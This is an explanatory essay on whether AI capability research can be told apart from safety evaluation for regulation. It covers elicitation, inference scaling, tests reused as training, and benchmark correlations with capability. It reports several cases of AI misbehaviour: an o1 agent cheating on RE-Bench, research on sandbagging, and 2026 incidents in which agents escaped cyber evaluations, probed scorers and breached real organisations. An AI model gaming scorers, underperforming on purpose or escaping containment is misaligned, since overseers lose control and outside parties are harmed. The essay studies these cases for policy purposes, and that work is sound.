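# Can AI capability research and safety evaluation be separated for regulation?

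## What would it mean to separate capability research from safety evaluation?

Capability research is work whose aim or effect is to make AI models able to do more, or to do the same things more cheaply or reliably. Safety evaluation is testing a model to learn what harm it could do, what harm it would tend to do, or what harm its safeguards stop. The companies that build frontier models (those at or near the highest general capability of their time) do both. Many proposals for regulating AI would slow or halt capability research while testing continues, or would require good measurement before anyone builds a more capable model. Both kinds of proposal require someone to be able to tell the two activities apart.

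Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slower capability gains would give risk prevention time to keep up. Two months later, Anthropic promised to keep each new frontier-advancing model out of capability research for its first 14 days, but exempted alignment, security and safety work. *Same Song, New Ticker*, published in the newsletter Tech Trenches, objected that Anthropic itself decides which work is exempt.

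Much of the difficulty comes from the words "aim or effect". Outsiders can't easily check an aim, since a company can describe the same experiment in several ways. An effect may appear only months later, too late for anyone deciding whether to permit the experiment. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) look for wording that a law or a voluntary commitment could use. They stress that their definition will not reliably track which activities end up improving models, because the boundaries are too fuzzy.

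### What the tests look like

In *Safety by Measurement*, a review of the literature on safety testing, Grey and Segerie (2025) say that an evaluation needs a specific property to assess, a method for gathering evidence about it, and a way to draw a conclusion from that evidence. The distinction they treat as most fundamental is between what a model can do and what it tends to do.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something harmful. In a simple version, a tester sets up a copy of a computer network with a known security hole, gives the model hacking tools, tells it to break in, and records how far it gets. If the model breaks in, the tester has shown that it can. Failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt or tool. Testers therefore try to get the model's best performance, hoping to put an upper bound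 on the risk.

Grey and Segerie reproduce a list of dangerous capabilities that includes AI development itself, meaning the ability to build new AI systems or to improve existing ones. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, tests for this ability with RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems in machine learning. A high score on such a test is a warning to a safety team and good news to a research manager. (The scores can also be hard to read. In one RE-Bench run that Grey and Segerie cite, an agent built on OpenAI's o1 model cheated instead of solving the task, so the run left open whether it had the skill.)

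A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. A common target is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. A tester can include a user's mistaken opinion with a question and check whether the model's answer shifts towards it. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) ran a sycophancy benchmark on models queried directly, with no extra software around them, and only 33.8% of the results counted as non-sycophantic. A model that can answer correctly may still give the flattering answer, which a test of knowledge alone would miss.

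Safeguards evaluations test whether the barriers around a model hold. Anthropic places classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous content, between its models and people who might seek help with biological weapons. To test these classifiers, it runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders who find a jailbreak, a way of getting past the barrier. In February 2026 the company set a goal of building an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as its hundreds of bounty participants combined. It built an automated attacker and compared the results with those of bounties that ran from 20 April to 11 September. The company says in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it met the goal in October. Grey and Segerie describe a similar test, the control evaluation, in which testers assume that the model itself is trying to get around the safety measures.

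### The apparatus

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Grey and Segerie treat a benchmark as a single measuring instrument and an evaluation as the whole assessment, which starts from the question of what could go wrong and may use several instruments. Benchmarks developed as a tool of capability research. Public leaderboards rank models by score, and *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) observes that benchmarking has historically accompanied the drive to maximise capability. The paper argues that safety benchmarks differ because they carry a judgement about what counts as harm.

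A training environment, like a benchmark, is a set of tasks with automatic scoring. A developer uses it to train a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and the training process strengthens whatever led to high scores. A developer can turn a benchmark of automatically graded programming problems into a training environment by using the grades to train the model, without changing the tasks.

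Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a test. The tester may rewrite the prompt, let the model try many times and keep the best attempt, or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on the kind of task being tested. Often the tester also builds a scaffold, software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Grey and Segerie complain that ordinary benchmarks often test the model without any of these aids and so understate what it can do.

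Test conditions can change results considerably, and the conditions that matter most are not always the ones one would expect. *Safety Under Scaffolding* found that, on identical items, switching between multiple-choice and open-ended questions changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. The type of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variance in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. These tests concerned properties such as bias and sycophancy, so they don't show that scaffolds matter little in general. A scaffold that barely affects whether a model flatters people may greatly affect whether it can finish a long hacking task.

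For long tasks, researchers often report a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The success rate matters as much as the length, because the same model will usually have a longer horizon if it has to succeed only half the time instead of nearly always.

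### Evaluation as one part of safety research

Safety research is much broader than safety evaluation. It also includes training models to behave as their developers intend (alignment), studying their internal workings, monitoring them in use, and protecting them against theft. According to Grey and Segerie, alignment research tries to strengthen a model's good tendencies and weaken its dangerous ones, whereas evaluation only tries to find out which tendencies the model has.

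The difference matters because evaluation, in principle, leaves the model unchanged, while alignment training that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully can also make it a better product. So a case for letting tests continue during a slowdown doesn't automatically cover all work described as safety. Anthropic's exemption covers this broader category. Even evaluation can produce a more capable model, since a tester who fine-tunes a model to draw out a dangerous skill creates a copy that is better at that skill than the original.

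### Four senses of "separate"

People who disagree about whether capability research and safety evaluation are separable may be answering different questions. There are at least four:

- Separation in measurement: does a safety score reflect anything besides capability?
- Separation in method: can people do one without the techniques of the other?
- Separation in effect: does work on one advance the other?
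- Separation in law and organisation: can a rule or an institution allow one and restrict the other?

Driving lessons and driving tests are separate in some senses but not in others. They are not separate in measurement, because an examiner scores the same skill that an instructor builds. Their methods differ, because an examiner needs a route and a marking sheet but no theory of how people learn to steer. Their effects are linked, because instructors teach what examiners mark, and a tougher test may produce better drivers or only drivers who are better at the test. Lessons and tests are still easy to separate in law. A state can employ examiners who never teach. It can also suspend lessons for a month while tests continue, because it is easy to tell whether a given car is being used for a lesson or a test.

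Dangerous-capability evaluations in AI are designed to measure capability. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* notes that the skill that lets a model tutor a chemistry student also helps someone who means harm. A test of that skill can't separate the harmful use from the harmless one. Whether a safety test is really measuring capability matters more for propensity tests, which are supposed to measure something else. Grey and Segerie point out that truthfulness requires both accurate knowledge and the honesty to report it. A model's truthfulness score may therefore rise simply because the model has learned more facts.

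Even specialists can misjudge whether their own tests measure safety. *Safety Under Scaffolding* publicly registered its test items before the study began, but its researchers later realised that some of them tested factual recall rather than a safety property. They kept those items as a control and added the sycophancy benchmark. Measurement scientists call this a problem of construct validity, which is whether a procedure measures what it claims to measure. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman give the example of a claim about a model's mathematical reasoning that rests only on its accuracy at answering maths problems. They write for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the US standards agency NIST that tests AI models.

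Elicitation makes capability research and safety evaluation hard to separate by method. Bengio and colleagues report that capability gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, such as refining it for specific tasks or letting it use more computing power on each answer. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model or gives it more attempts is doing something very similar, for a different reason. Safeguards tests measure something other than the underlying model's capability, such as whether a classifier blocks a request, but they may still take advanced technical work to run. Anthropic described its plan for an automated attacker as a research problem on which progress might be hard to predict.

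Some evaluators present the benefit to developers as a purpose of their work. Keller and colleagues say so in their title, and they describe better measurement as something American companies rely on both to develop AI and to judge its risks. This isn't an admission of a fault, but it means that calling an activity "only measurement" isn't enough by itself to show that it has no effect on capabilities.

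The legal sense requires less than the others, because a rule can still work if it misclassifies some activities. Westover and Sheffield say they would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let real capability research pass as something else, and they propose to disregard activities that use little computing power. A rule also doesn't have to distinguish testing from development. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI said it had suspended both the training and the evaluation of its most capable models while it worked on safety and security.

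### An exemption and an order

Policymakers can use the distinction in two ways. They can write a safety exemption, which frees safety work from a restriction on capability research. Or they can require measurement before regulators set limits or before developers build more capable models. One law could do both. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with testing and auditing among its five principles, and also speed limits to stop AI systems from fully taking over the work of building their successors.

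An exemption for safety work depends most on separation in method and in effect. If evaluators need capability techniques to run their tests, the exemption has to allow some of those techniques, and a company may then use them for other purposes. If test results speed up development, the exemption weakens the restriction even when everyone is honest. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrow definition of capability work, though they see the appeal of counting everything an AI company does as capability work, which would be the simplest robust rule. The narrow definition is better in their view partly because it lets companies spend their remaining computing power on making models safer, but someone has to enforce the line it draws. They suggest that, if enforcement proves too hard, dropping the exemption for safety work would make their definition easier to apply.

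A rule that requires safeguards before further capability gains can tolerate an overlap between capability and safety measures that would ruin a safety benchmark. Under a proposal that InfoCom attributes to OpenAI's leaders, a company would have to show that it has adequate safeguards each time its models are about to pass a set capability threshold. For the threshold, OpenAI favours perplexity, an index of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, in combination with other evaluations. Perplexity measures capability, which is what the threshold requires, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and that the index misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The safeguards need tests that measure more than the model's capability. A rule that requires measurement first also depends on good measurement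 becoming available, and Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, in part because models more often distinguish a test from real use.

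## Can a safety test be run without doing capability work?

A team that tests a model for dangerous cyber skills spends much of its time on the same kind of work as a team building a coding product. Both need hard tasks and a reliable way to mark them, and both want the model to do as well as it can. The testers' work differs most at the start, when they decide which harm to look for, and at the end, when they judge how much risk a score implies.

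### From a feared harm to a scored task

An evaluation starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause what harm and where an AI model would help them. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, asked for tests built this way in a 2025 call for proposals. It wanted tasks that are bottlenecks on the way to a catastrophe, and it preferred tests of cyber offence to tests of general coding. Little of this work helps with product development, where the equivalent step is deciding which customers to serve. For example, knowing that a criminal gang lacks people who can move unnoticed through a company's network doesn't help a developer improve a coding assistant.

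Testers can't attack a real hospital to find out whether a model could, so they set proxy tasks. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to find a hidden piece of text by exploiting a flaw in a practice system. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also runs cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model must work through in stages. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours for the range called The Last Ones, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. A firm that sells automated security testing would find that range useful. Biology safety tests overlap with commercial uses too. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested gpt-oss, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. In some of the tests, the model had to find mistakes in laboratory protocols. The researchers call most of their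 biology tests benign proxies, and a biotech company would pay for an assistant that did well on them.

Someone then has to write the code that marks the answers. For capture-the-flag, this can be as simple as checking whether the model submitted the hidden text. Marking code can have bugs. In one set of runs, METR's scorer rejected some correct answers because they contained stray spaces or line breaks, and METR had to score them again. Open Philanthropy asks for fine-grained marking rather than pass or fail, so that a tester can distinguish a model that nearly succeeded from one that made no progress. A product team that did this work would have an automatic measure of whether each change improved its model.

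A released model usually declines to help with an attack, so testing it as released may measure its refusals rather than its ability to help. Attackers can sometimes get around refusals, or remove them if they have the weights. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies should report results both with and without safety measures. They note that a version without refusals may never have existed, because developers often train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time. In that case the company has to build one for the test. Wallace and colleagues did this with further training, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero while general ability held steady. Product work involves a milder version of this, training a model to stop refusing harmless questions from nurses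 or security staff.

### Getting the best performance

Safety testing most resembles product development during elicitation. The techniques in AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* range from better prompts to groups of model copies that criticise one another, and anyone building a commercial agent would try the same things. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), describes elicitation as "applying capability enhancing techniques to advance understanding of a model's full capabilities". Under that framework, elicitation includes fine-tuning the model on the capability being tested. AISI wants safety researchers and the "broader capabilities communities" to develop shared elicitation practices.

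Evaluators don't necessarily have to invent better techniques than developers have. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) measured the time horizons of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 using the scaffolds each company had built for its coding product, then compared the results with earlier measurements that used METR's own general-purpose scaffolds. When METR resampled the results, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of samples and Codex did in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. One likely reason the commercial scaffolds showed no clear advantage is that people mostly use them interactively, checking on the agent as it works, whereas METR's tasks leave the agent alone. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. For these two models, at least, an evaluator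 could have used an existing commercial scaffold without doing any scaffold research.

Evaluators take this trouble because a poor effort yields only a lower bound on what the model can do. Suppose that a model breaks into a practice network on 5% of its attempts. A tester who runs it once will most likely see a failure. An attacker can run it 20 times, and if the attempts are independent, the chance that all 20 fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The chance of at least one success is therefore

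1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64, or 64%.

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, a tester who makes 20 attempts has a 36% chance of seeing no successes, and needs 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

The independence assumption matters a lot. If the 5% is an average over 20 networks, one of which the model always breaks into and 19 of which it never does, repeated attempts don't help the attacker with any of them. The attacker also needs to recognise a success, which is easy for a break-in. But a novice who gets 20 different answers to a chemistry question may not know which one is right.

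Limits other than a small number of attempts can also hide a skill in a test. AISI found that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could not finish a range built around industrial control equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-network sections, so its failure does not show how well it could attack the equipment. Bengio and colleagues cite reports that outsiders used scaffolds to get more cyber capability out of some models than pre-release tests had found. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, points out that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation method is a claim about only one testing configuration.

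A model might also underperform on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. Grey and Segerie cite research in which language models were made to do badly on tests of dangerous skills while keeping their scores on general benchmarks. Fine-tuning might expose skills hidden this way, but Open Philanthropy listed its reliability as an open question. If it is reliable, evaluators will have a safety reason to use the elicitation method that most resembles capability research.

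### How much elicitation adds

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to put these gains on one scale. It estimates how much more compute a developer would have had to use in initial training to get the same improvement. If a model trained with compute C performs as well, once enhanced, as an unenhanced model trained with C′, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. For example, Toolformer, a small model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on some factual and mathematical benchmarks. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those benchmarks was more than 20.

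Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, and the fine-tuning they required typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. A gain of 20 on arithmetic also doesn't imply the same gain on other tasks, because learning to use a calculator doesn't make a model better at chemistry.

METR (2024) tested GPT-4 agents on 195 moderately easy tasks, including web programming, fixing broken servers and answering difficult science questions. With the same basic scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4 succeeded on about 5% of the tasks, and the version that OpenAI had trained further and updated in June 2023 succeeded on about 30%. METR then tried to improve the agent by rewriting the prompts, adding tools, and training a second model on almost 9,000 human ratings to choose the best of eight possible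 actions at each step. This raised the success rate to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

*We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accuses organisations such as METR of either missing the relevant capabilities and creating false confidence, or doing "public competitive elicitation & amplification work". A commenter replied that OpenAI's own training had dwarfed METR's elicitation efforts. METR's results above support the commenter's view, though METR had only limited access to the model and the tasks were not particularly dangerous. The accusation would be stronger if evaluators published techniques that developers didn't already have.

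The larger gains reported in 2026 come mostly from letting models work for longer. Testers usually cap how many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) a model may use on a task. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes how AISI and the security company Irregular raised those caps on parts of their private cyber tests. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success grew by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the budget, so each further gain of that size took twice as many extra tokens as the last. A run at AISI's limit cost only about $10 on average, and the expense comes from doing many runs on many tasks.

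AISI researchers then checked whether this held outside cyber. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models the same simple scaffold on five public benchmarks. They raised the token budgets and let the models submit multiple answers, counting a task as solved if any answer was right. The gains below are averages across the models, in percentage points except for HealthBench's budget gain, which is in points on that benchmark's own scale.

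| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Budget tested | Gain from larger budget | Gain from repeated submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
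| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The gains from larger token budgets look tiny on the software benchmarks because their usual budgets are already large. When AISI raised the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens, software scores rose by about 25%. Gains on FrontierMath varied widely between models, and the study used only 12 problems. HealthBench scores barely changed with a larger budget.

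Part of the gain from resubmitting came from feedback on whether each answer was correct, which not every user has. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points when the model received this feedback and 9.3 when it was told only that its answer had been saved. A hacker does get this feedback, by seeing whether a break-in worked.

The token budget used in a test also affects how fast the risk appears to grow. AISI estimates that frontier models complete cyber tasks about 2 hours long 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens, and tasks about 14 hours long at the same success rate with 50 million. For models released over the past year, the trend in task length is about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A regulator who relied on the smaller budget would underestimate both the risk and how fast it is growing.

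This kind of elicitation takes more money than ingenuity. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept their methods simple. This matters for separation because an evaluator who raises a token cap hasn't discovered a new way to make models smarter. The results can still be useful to a product team, though. Irregular proposes judging whether an attack would be economical by its cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. A software company would use the same figure to decide whether an agent is cheaper than a programmer.

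Generating more tokens can also make up for some training. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a developer who uses a tenth as much compute for training needs roughly 25 times as much for running the model to compensate. The gains level off beyond a certain amount of running compute, and models with more training do better at any amount. So elicitation can't replace capability research entirely, but a rule that limits training compute and not running compute will lose some of its effect.

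### How a test becomes training material

A dangerous-capability evaluation with automatic scoring can serve as a training environment if the model succeeds at least occasionally. In the earlier example, 20 attempts at a 5% success rate produce one success on average. A tester would record that success and a trainer would use it to adjust the model, but until then they do the same work with the same code. Davidson and colleagues describe a simple version of this kind of training from before 2024, in which models wrote programming puzzles and solutions, a program checked the solutions, and researchers fine-tuned a model on the correct ones. The fine-tuning took about 0.04% of the original training compute.

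The features that make a test informative can also make it better for training. If a test is marked only pass or fail, a model that never passes gives the trainer no successful attempts to reinforce. Fine-grained marking gives credit for partial progress, so a trainer can start with a much weaker model. Open Philanthropy also wanted tasks to offer chances for feedback and repeated tries, which are useful for training too.

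Wallace and colleagues wanted to know what an attacker with machine-learning expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars could do with gpt-oss after downloading it, so they trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained partly on question sets that other researchers had published as tests, including one that Bowen and colleagues cite as a measure of harmful capability. For hacking, they trained on the easier capture-the-flag challenges and kept the professional-level ones for the final test.

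The safety test also drew on product work. The team used the same training software as OpenAI's reasoning models, along with web-browsing data that OpenAI had used to train its commercial product Deep Research. The training improved results on many biology tests, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. The model still trailed OpenAI's o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests. Running many copies of the model and taking the most common answer, a standard elicitation technique, did not improve its results. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss, though it did not release the more dangerous version trained for the test.

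A company could have run nearly the same project to build a research assistant for biologists. This one was an evaluation because of how the result was used and the decision to withhold the model. An inspector who saw only the training run would have had trouble telling the two apart.

If a model has trained on a test's questions, its score is no longer a fair measure of its skill. This is why Wallace and colleagues held back the hardest challenges and Open Philanthropy wants private test sets. Secrecy keeps outsiders from training on a test, but it does not stop a company from training on tests it wrote itself, and developers already have commercial reasons to treat benchmarks as targets.

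### The parts that stand apart

No scoring program can turn a benchmark result into a level of risk. METR judged that further development of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would pose low risk under its threat models, one of which was AI systems speeding up AI research. To reach this judgment, METR extrapolated its time-horizon measurements six months ahead on aggressive assumptions, read the model's reasoning traces, and relied on OpenAI's statements about training and expected capabilities. It could not rule out a sudden break in the trend. AISI notes that its cyber ranges are small, undefended networks, so success there doesn't show that a model could beat an alert security team.

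Some researchers try to make this judgement more systematic. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) includes a procedure in which a language model examines a benchmark task, infers what else a model that can solve it could probably do, and estimates the effect on cybercrime. The instructions include a warning that the estimating model has been overconfident in the past. Whether or not the estimates are accurate, producing them doesn't make any model better at hacking.

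Studies with human participants are also largely free of capability work. OpenAI's threshold for high biological risk depends on whether a model gives novices meaningful help that they wouldn't otherwise have. The direct way to test this is to give some volunteers the model and others only ordinary resources, then compare how well they do on a harmless substitute for the dangerous task. Such a study needs volunteers, supervisors and a suitable laboratory much more than it needs machine-learning engineers. A company could advertise a good result, but the model doesn't change unless someone trains it on the volunteers' conversations.

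A propensity evaluation measures how a model behaves by default, so heavy elicitation, which pushes the model towards its best performance, would spoil the result. The main skill is writing test situations that the model mistakes for real ones. Tests of agents still need tools and some scaffold, but an ordinary commercial scaffold is often enough.

An auditor can learn a good deal without running the model, by comparing a company's public statements with its internal test results, training data and descriptions of its safeguards. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that such information helps outside evaluators find blind spots and verify safety claims. It can also help competitors, because an evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Confidentiality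 agreements and limits on what each evaluator can see reduce that risk.

A regulator could continue all of these during a complete stop to capability research, but they would be a poor substitute for elicitation when a new model arrives. For example, although an auditor can discover that a company skipped a test, someone still has to run the test to learn what the model can do.

### When the test is the hazard

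To find out whether a model is dangerous, evaluators run it in a more dangerous form than the public gets. Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator could use a version without refusals to carry out a cyberattack, and that leaked findings about weak safeguards would help other attackers. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) counts some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. Wallace and colleagues published only an outline of their training procedure for that reason.

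In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a cyber evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR said the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. The automatic scoring that makes these tests practical also gave the agents a target.

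At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. A safety exemption for all testing would have covered the evaluations that led to both companies' incidents.

Both companies later restricted testing as well as training. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations from July and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models, evaluating them and running them with tools. The Associated Press linked that pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI itself reported that the trigger was an agent that got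 past a restriction on internet access during a training run on 20 September.

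## Do safety benchmarks measure anything other than capability?

A regulator could require every new model to beat its predecessor on a safety benchmark. If scores on that benchmark rise whenever models become more capable, a developer can comply by training a bigger model. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines how many safety benchmarks have this problem. The paper's title refers to presenting capability gains as safety gains, deliberately or not.

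### One capability score per model

The study covered 26 chat models whose weights anyone can download, the strongest being Mixtral 8x22B and Llama 3 70B. It also covered 27 base models, which lack the extra training that turns a model into an assistant. Ren and colleagues collected the models' results on 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense, and standardised them so that each benchmark had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighting of the 12 benchmarks that spreads the models out most. A model's capability score is its weighted total:

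capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ is the model's standardised result on the first benchmark and w₁ is that benchmark's weight. The combined score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results and 78% in the base models'.

Next they ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and computed the Spearman correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. For comparison, the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, have a correlation of about 0.82. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 0.4 as low.

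### What a correlation of 0.9 implies

Take five invented models and two invented safety tests, on which higher scores mean safer.

| Model | Capability score | Test X | Test Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 41 | 48 |
| B | −1 | 50 | 70 |
| C | 0 | 63 | 55 |
| D | 1 | 58 | 40 |
| E | 3 | 74 | 62 |

Test X puts the models in order of capability, except that C and D trade places. Those two are each one rank out, so the squared rank differences add up to 2. For five models, the Spearman formula gives

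1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × (5² − 1)) = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

In nine of the ten possible pairs of models, the more capable model scores higher on Test X. If a regulator sets a pass mark of 55, A and B fail and the three more capable models pass. B's developer could probably pass by training a model as capable as D, without doing any safety research. On Test Y, the squared differences add up to 20 and the correlation is 0, so extra capability doesn't help a model pass. B gets the best score and D, which is more capable, gets the worst.

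A benchmark score can correlate highly with capability and still rise very little. If the five scores on Test X were 70.1, 70.2, 70.4, 70.3 and 70.5, the correlation would still be 0.9, but E would score only 0.4 points higher than A. The commenter nostalgebraist raised this issue under a LessWrong post about the study, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024). In reply, adamk agreed that a benchmark whose scores barely vary is usually less open to safetywashing, even if its correlation with capability is high.

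### Which safety scores rise with capability

Around half of the safety benchmarks in the study were highly correlated with capability. These are some of the results for chat models:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
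| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around refusals | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

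Safety researchers have used QuALITY to study how people could supervise models that know more than they do, but the benchmark itself measures reading comprehension.

Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge track capability, while scores on tests of moral behaviour may not, but they warn against relying on that distinction without measuring the correlation. Their results for adversarial robustness, a model's resistance to inputs designed to make it fail, show why. Scores on ANLI, a set of language questions chosen because earlier models got them wrong, had a correlation of about 0.82 with capability. Scores on jailbreak tests, which people justify with much the same arguments, had weak or moderate negative correlations with capability.

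Whether a safety benchmark tracks capability can depend even on the scoring rule. A well-calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. One common measure, the Brier score, adds calibration error to a second term that shrinks as confident answers become more accurate. Suppose one model always gives 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, while another always gives 60% and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, where lower is better. Across chat models answering MMLU, a general knowledge test, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20, though this rose to 0.48 on another set of questions.

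A rule that requires a higher score on ETHICS or TruthfulQA therefore rewards capability research. An exemption that counts any project that raises such a score as safety work would do the same, because training a larger model would qualify. The larger model may give more truthful answers, but it will probably also contain more information about weapons, so its overall risk may not fall. Ren and colleagues note that the research community often labels work as safety research because a safety team did it, so the author's job title would be an equally poor test for an exemption.

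WMDP measures capability about as directly as QuALITY does, but its scoring is reversed, so a model that knows more about biological weapons gets a worse score. A developer can't meet a rule requiring a better WMDP score by making the model more capable in general. It has to remove or suppress the hazardous knowledge, or release a weaker model. So a safety score can be useful in a rule even if it measures only capability, provided the rule penalises that capability.

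### Objections and replies

A second commenter on the LessWrong post, shash42, argued that the correlations reflect how AI has progressed more than what the benchmarks measure. More capable models tend to be newer, and their developers may have used more safety techniques on them, so safety scores could rise with capability even if capability didn't cause the rise. The correlation for WMDP could also reverse, with scores rising as capability does, if developers start to remove hazardous knowledge from their strongest models.

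adamk accepted most of this. The correlations depend on which models and capability benchmarks one picks, they don't show causation, and the researchers don't claim that they will hold for later models. adamk defended them as a practical first step towards finding out which safety problems will persist as models grow, and thought the method made most sense when comparing models trained in similar ways. The paper also recommends checking benchmarks again whenever training techniques change.

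The study's results can change a lot depending on which models are sampled. On HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks, the correlation was −0.79 for base models and −0.31 for chat models. On the ambiguous questions in BBQ, a test of social bias, it was 0.31 for base models and −0.37 for chat models. The 26 chat models also came from only eight developers, and eight of the models were different sizes of Qwen 1.5, so the sample provides less independent evidence than 26 unrelated models would.

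shash42 also pointed out that someone could game the method by adding models with extra safety training until the correlation fell. adamk didn't answer this directly, although comparing only similarly trained models would leave less room for it. A regulator could reduce the problem further by fixing the list of models before anyone sees the results.

Another objection is that two things can be correlated without being the same. Tall people tend to weigh more, but a person can lose weight without getting shorter. Likewise, a training method might make a model more truthful without making it better at anything else. adamk and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark that correlates highly with capability may fail to capture how the safety property could diverge from capability. They also hope that researchers will find training methods that make as many safety properties as possible improve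 with capability. Safety scores would then become even less useful for distinguishing safety work from capability work.

adamk and colleagues also say that their criticism is not about "diagnostic" benchmarks, which check whether a model has reached some threshold of capability. They are concerned with benchmarks that researchers try to improve on. Most dangerous-capability evaluations are diagnostic, so the criticism isn't aimed at them.

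### Studies from 2025 and 2026

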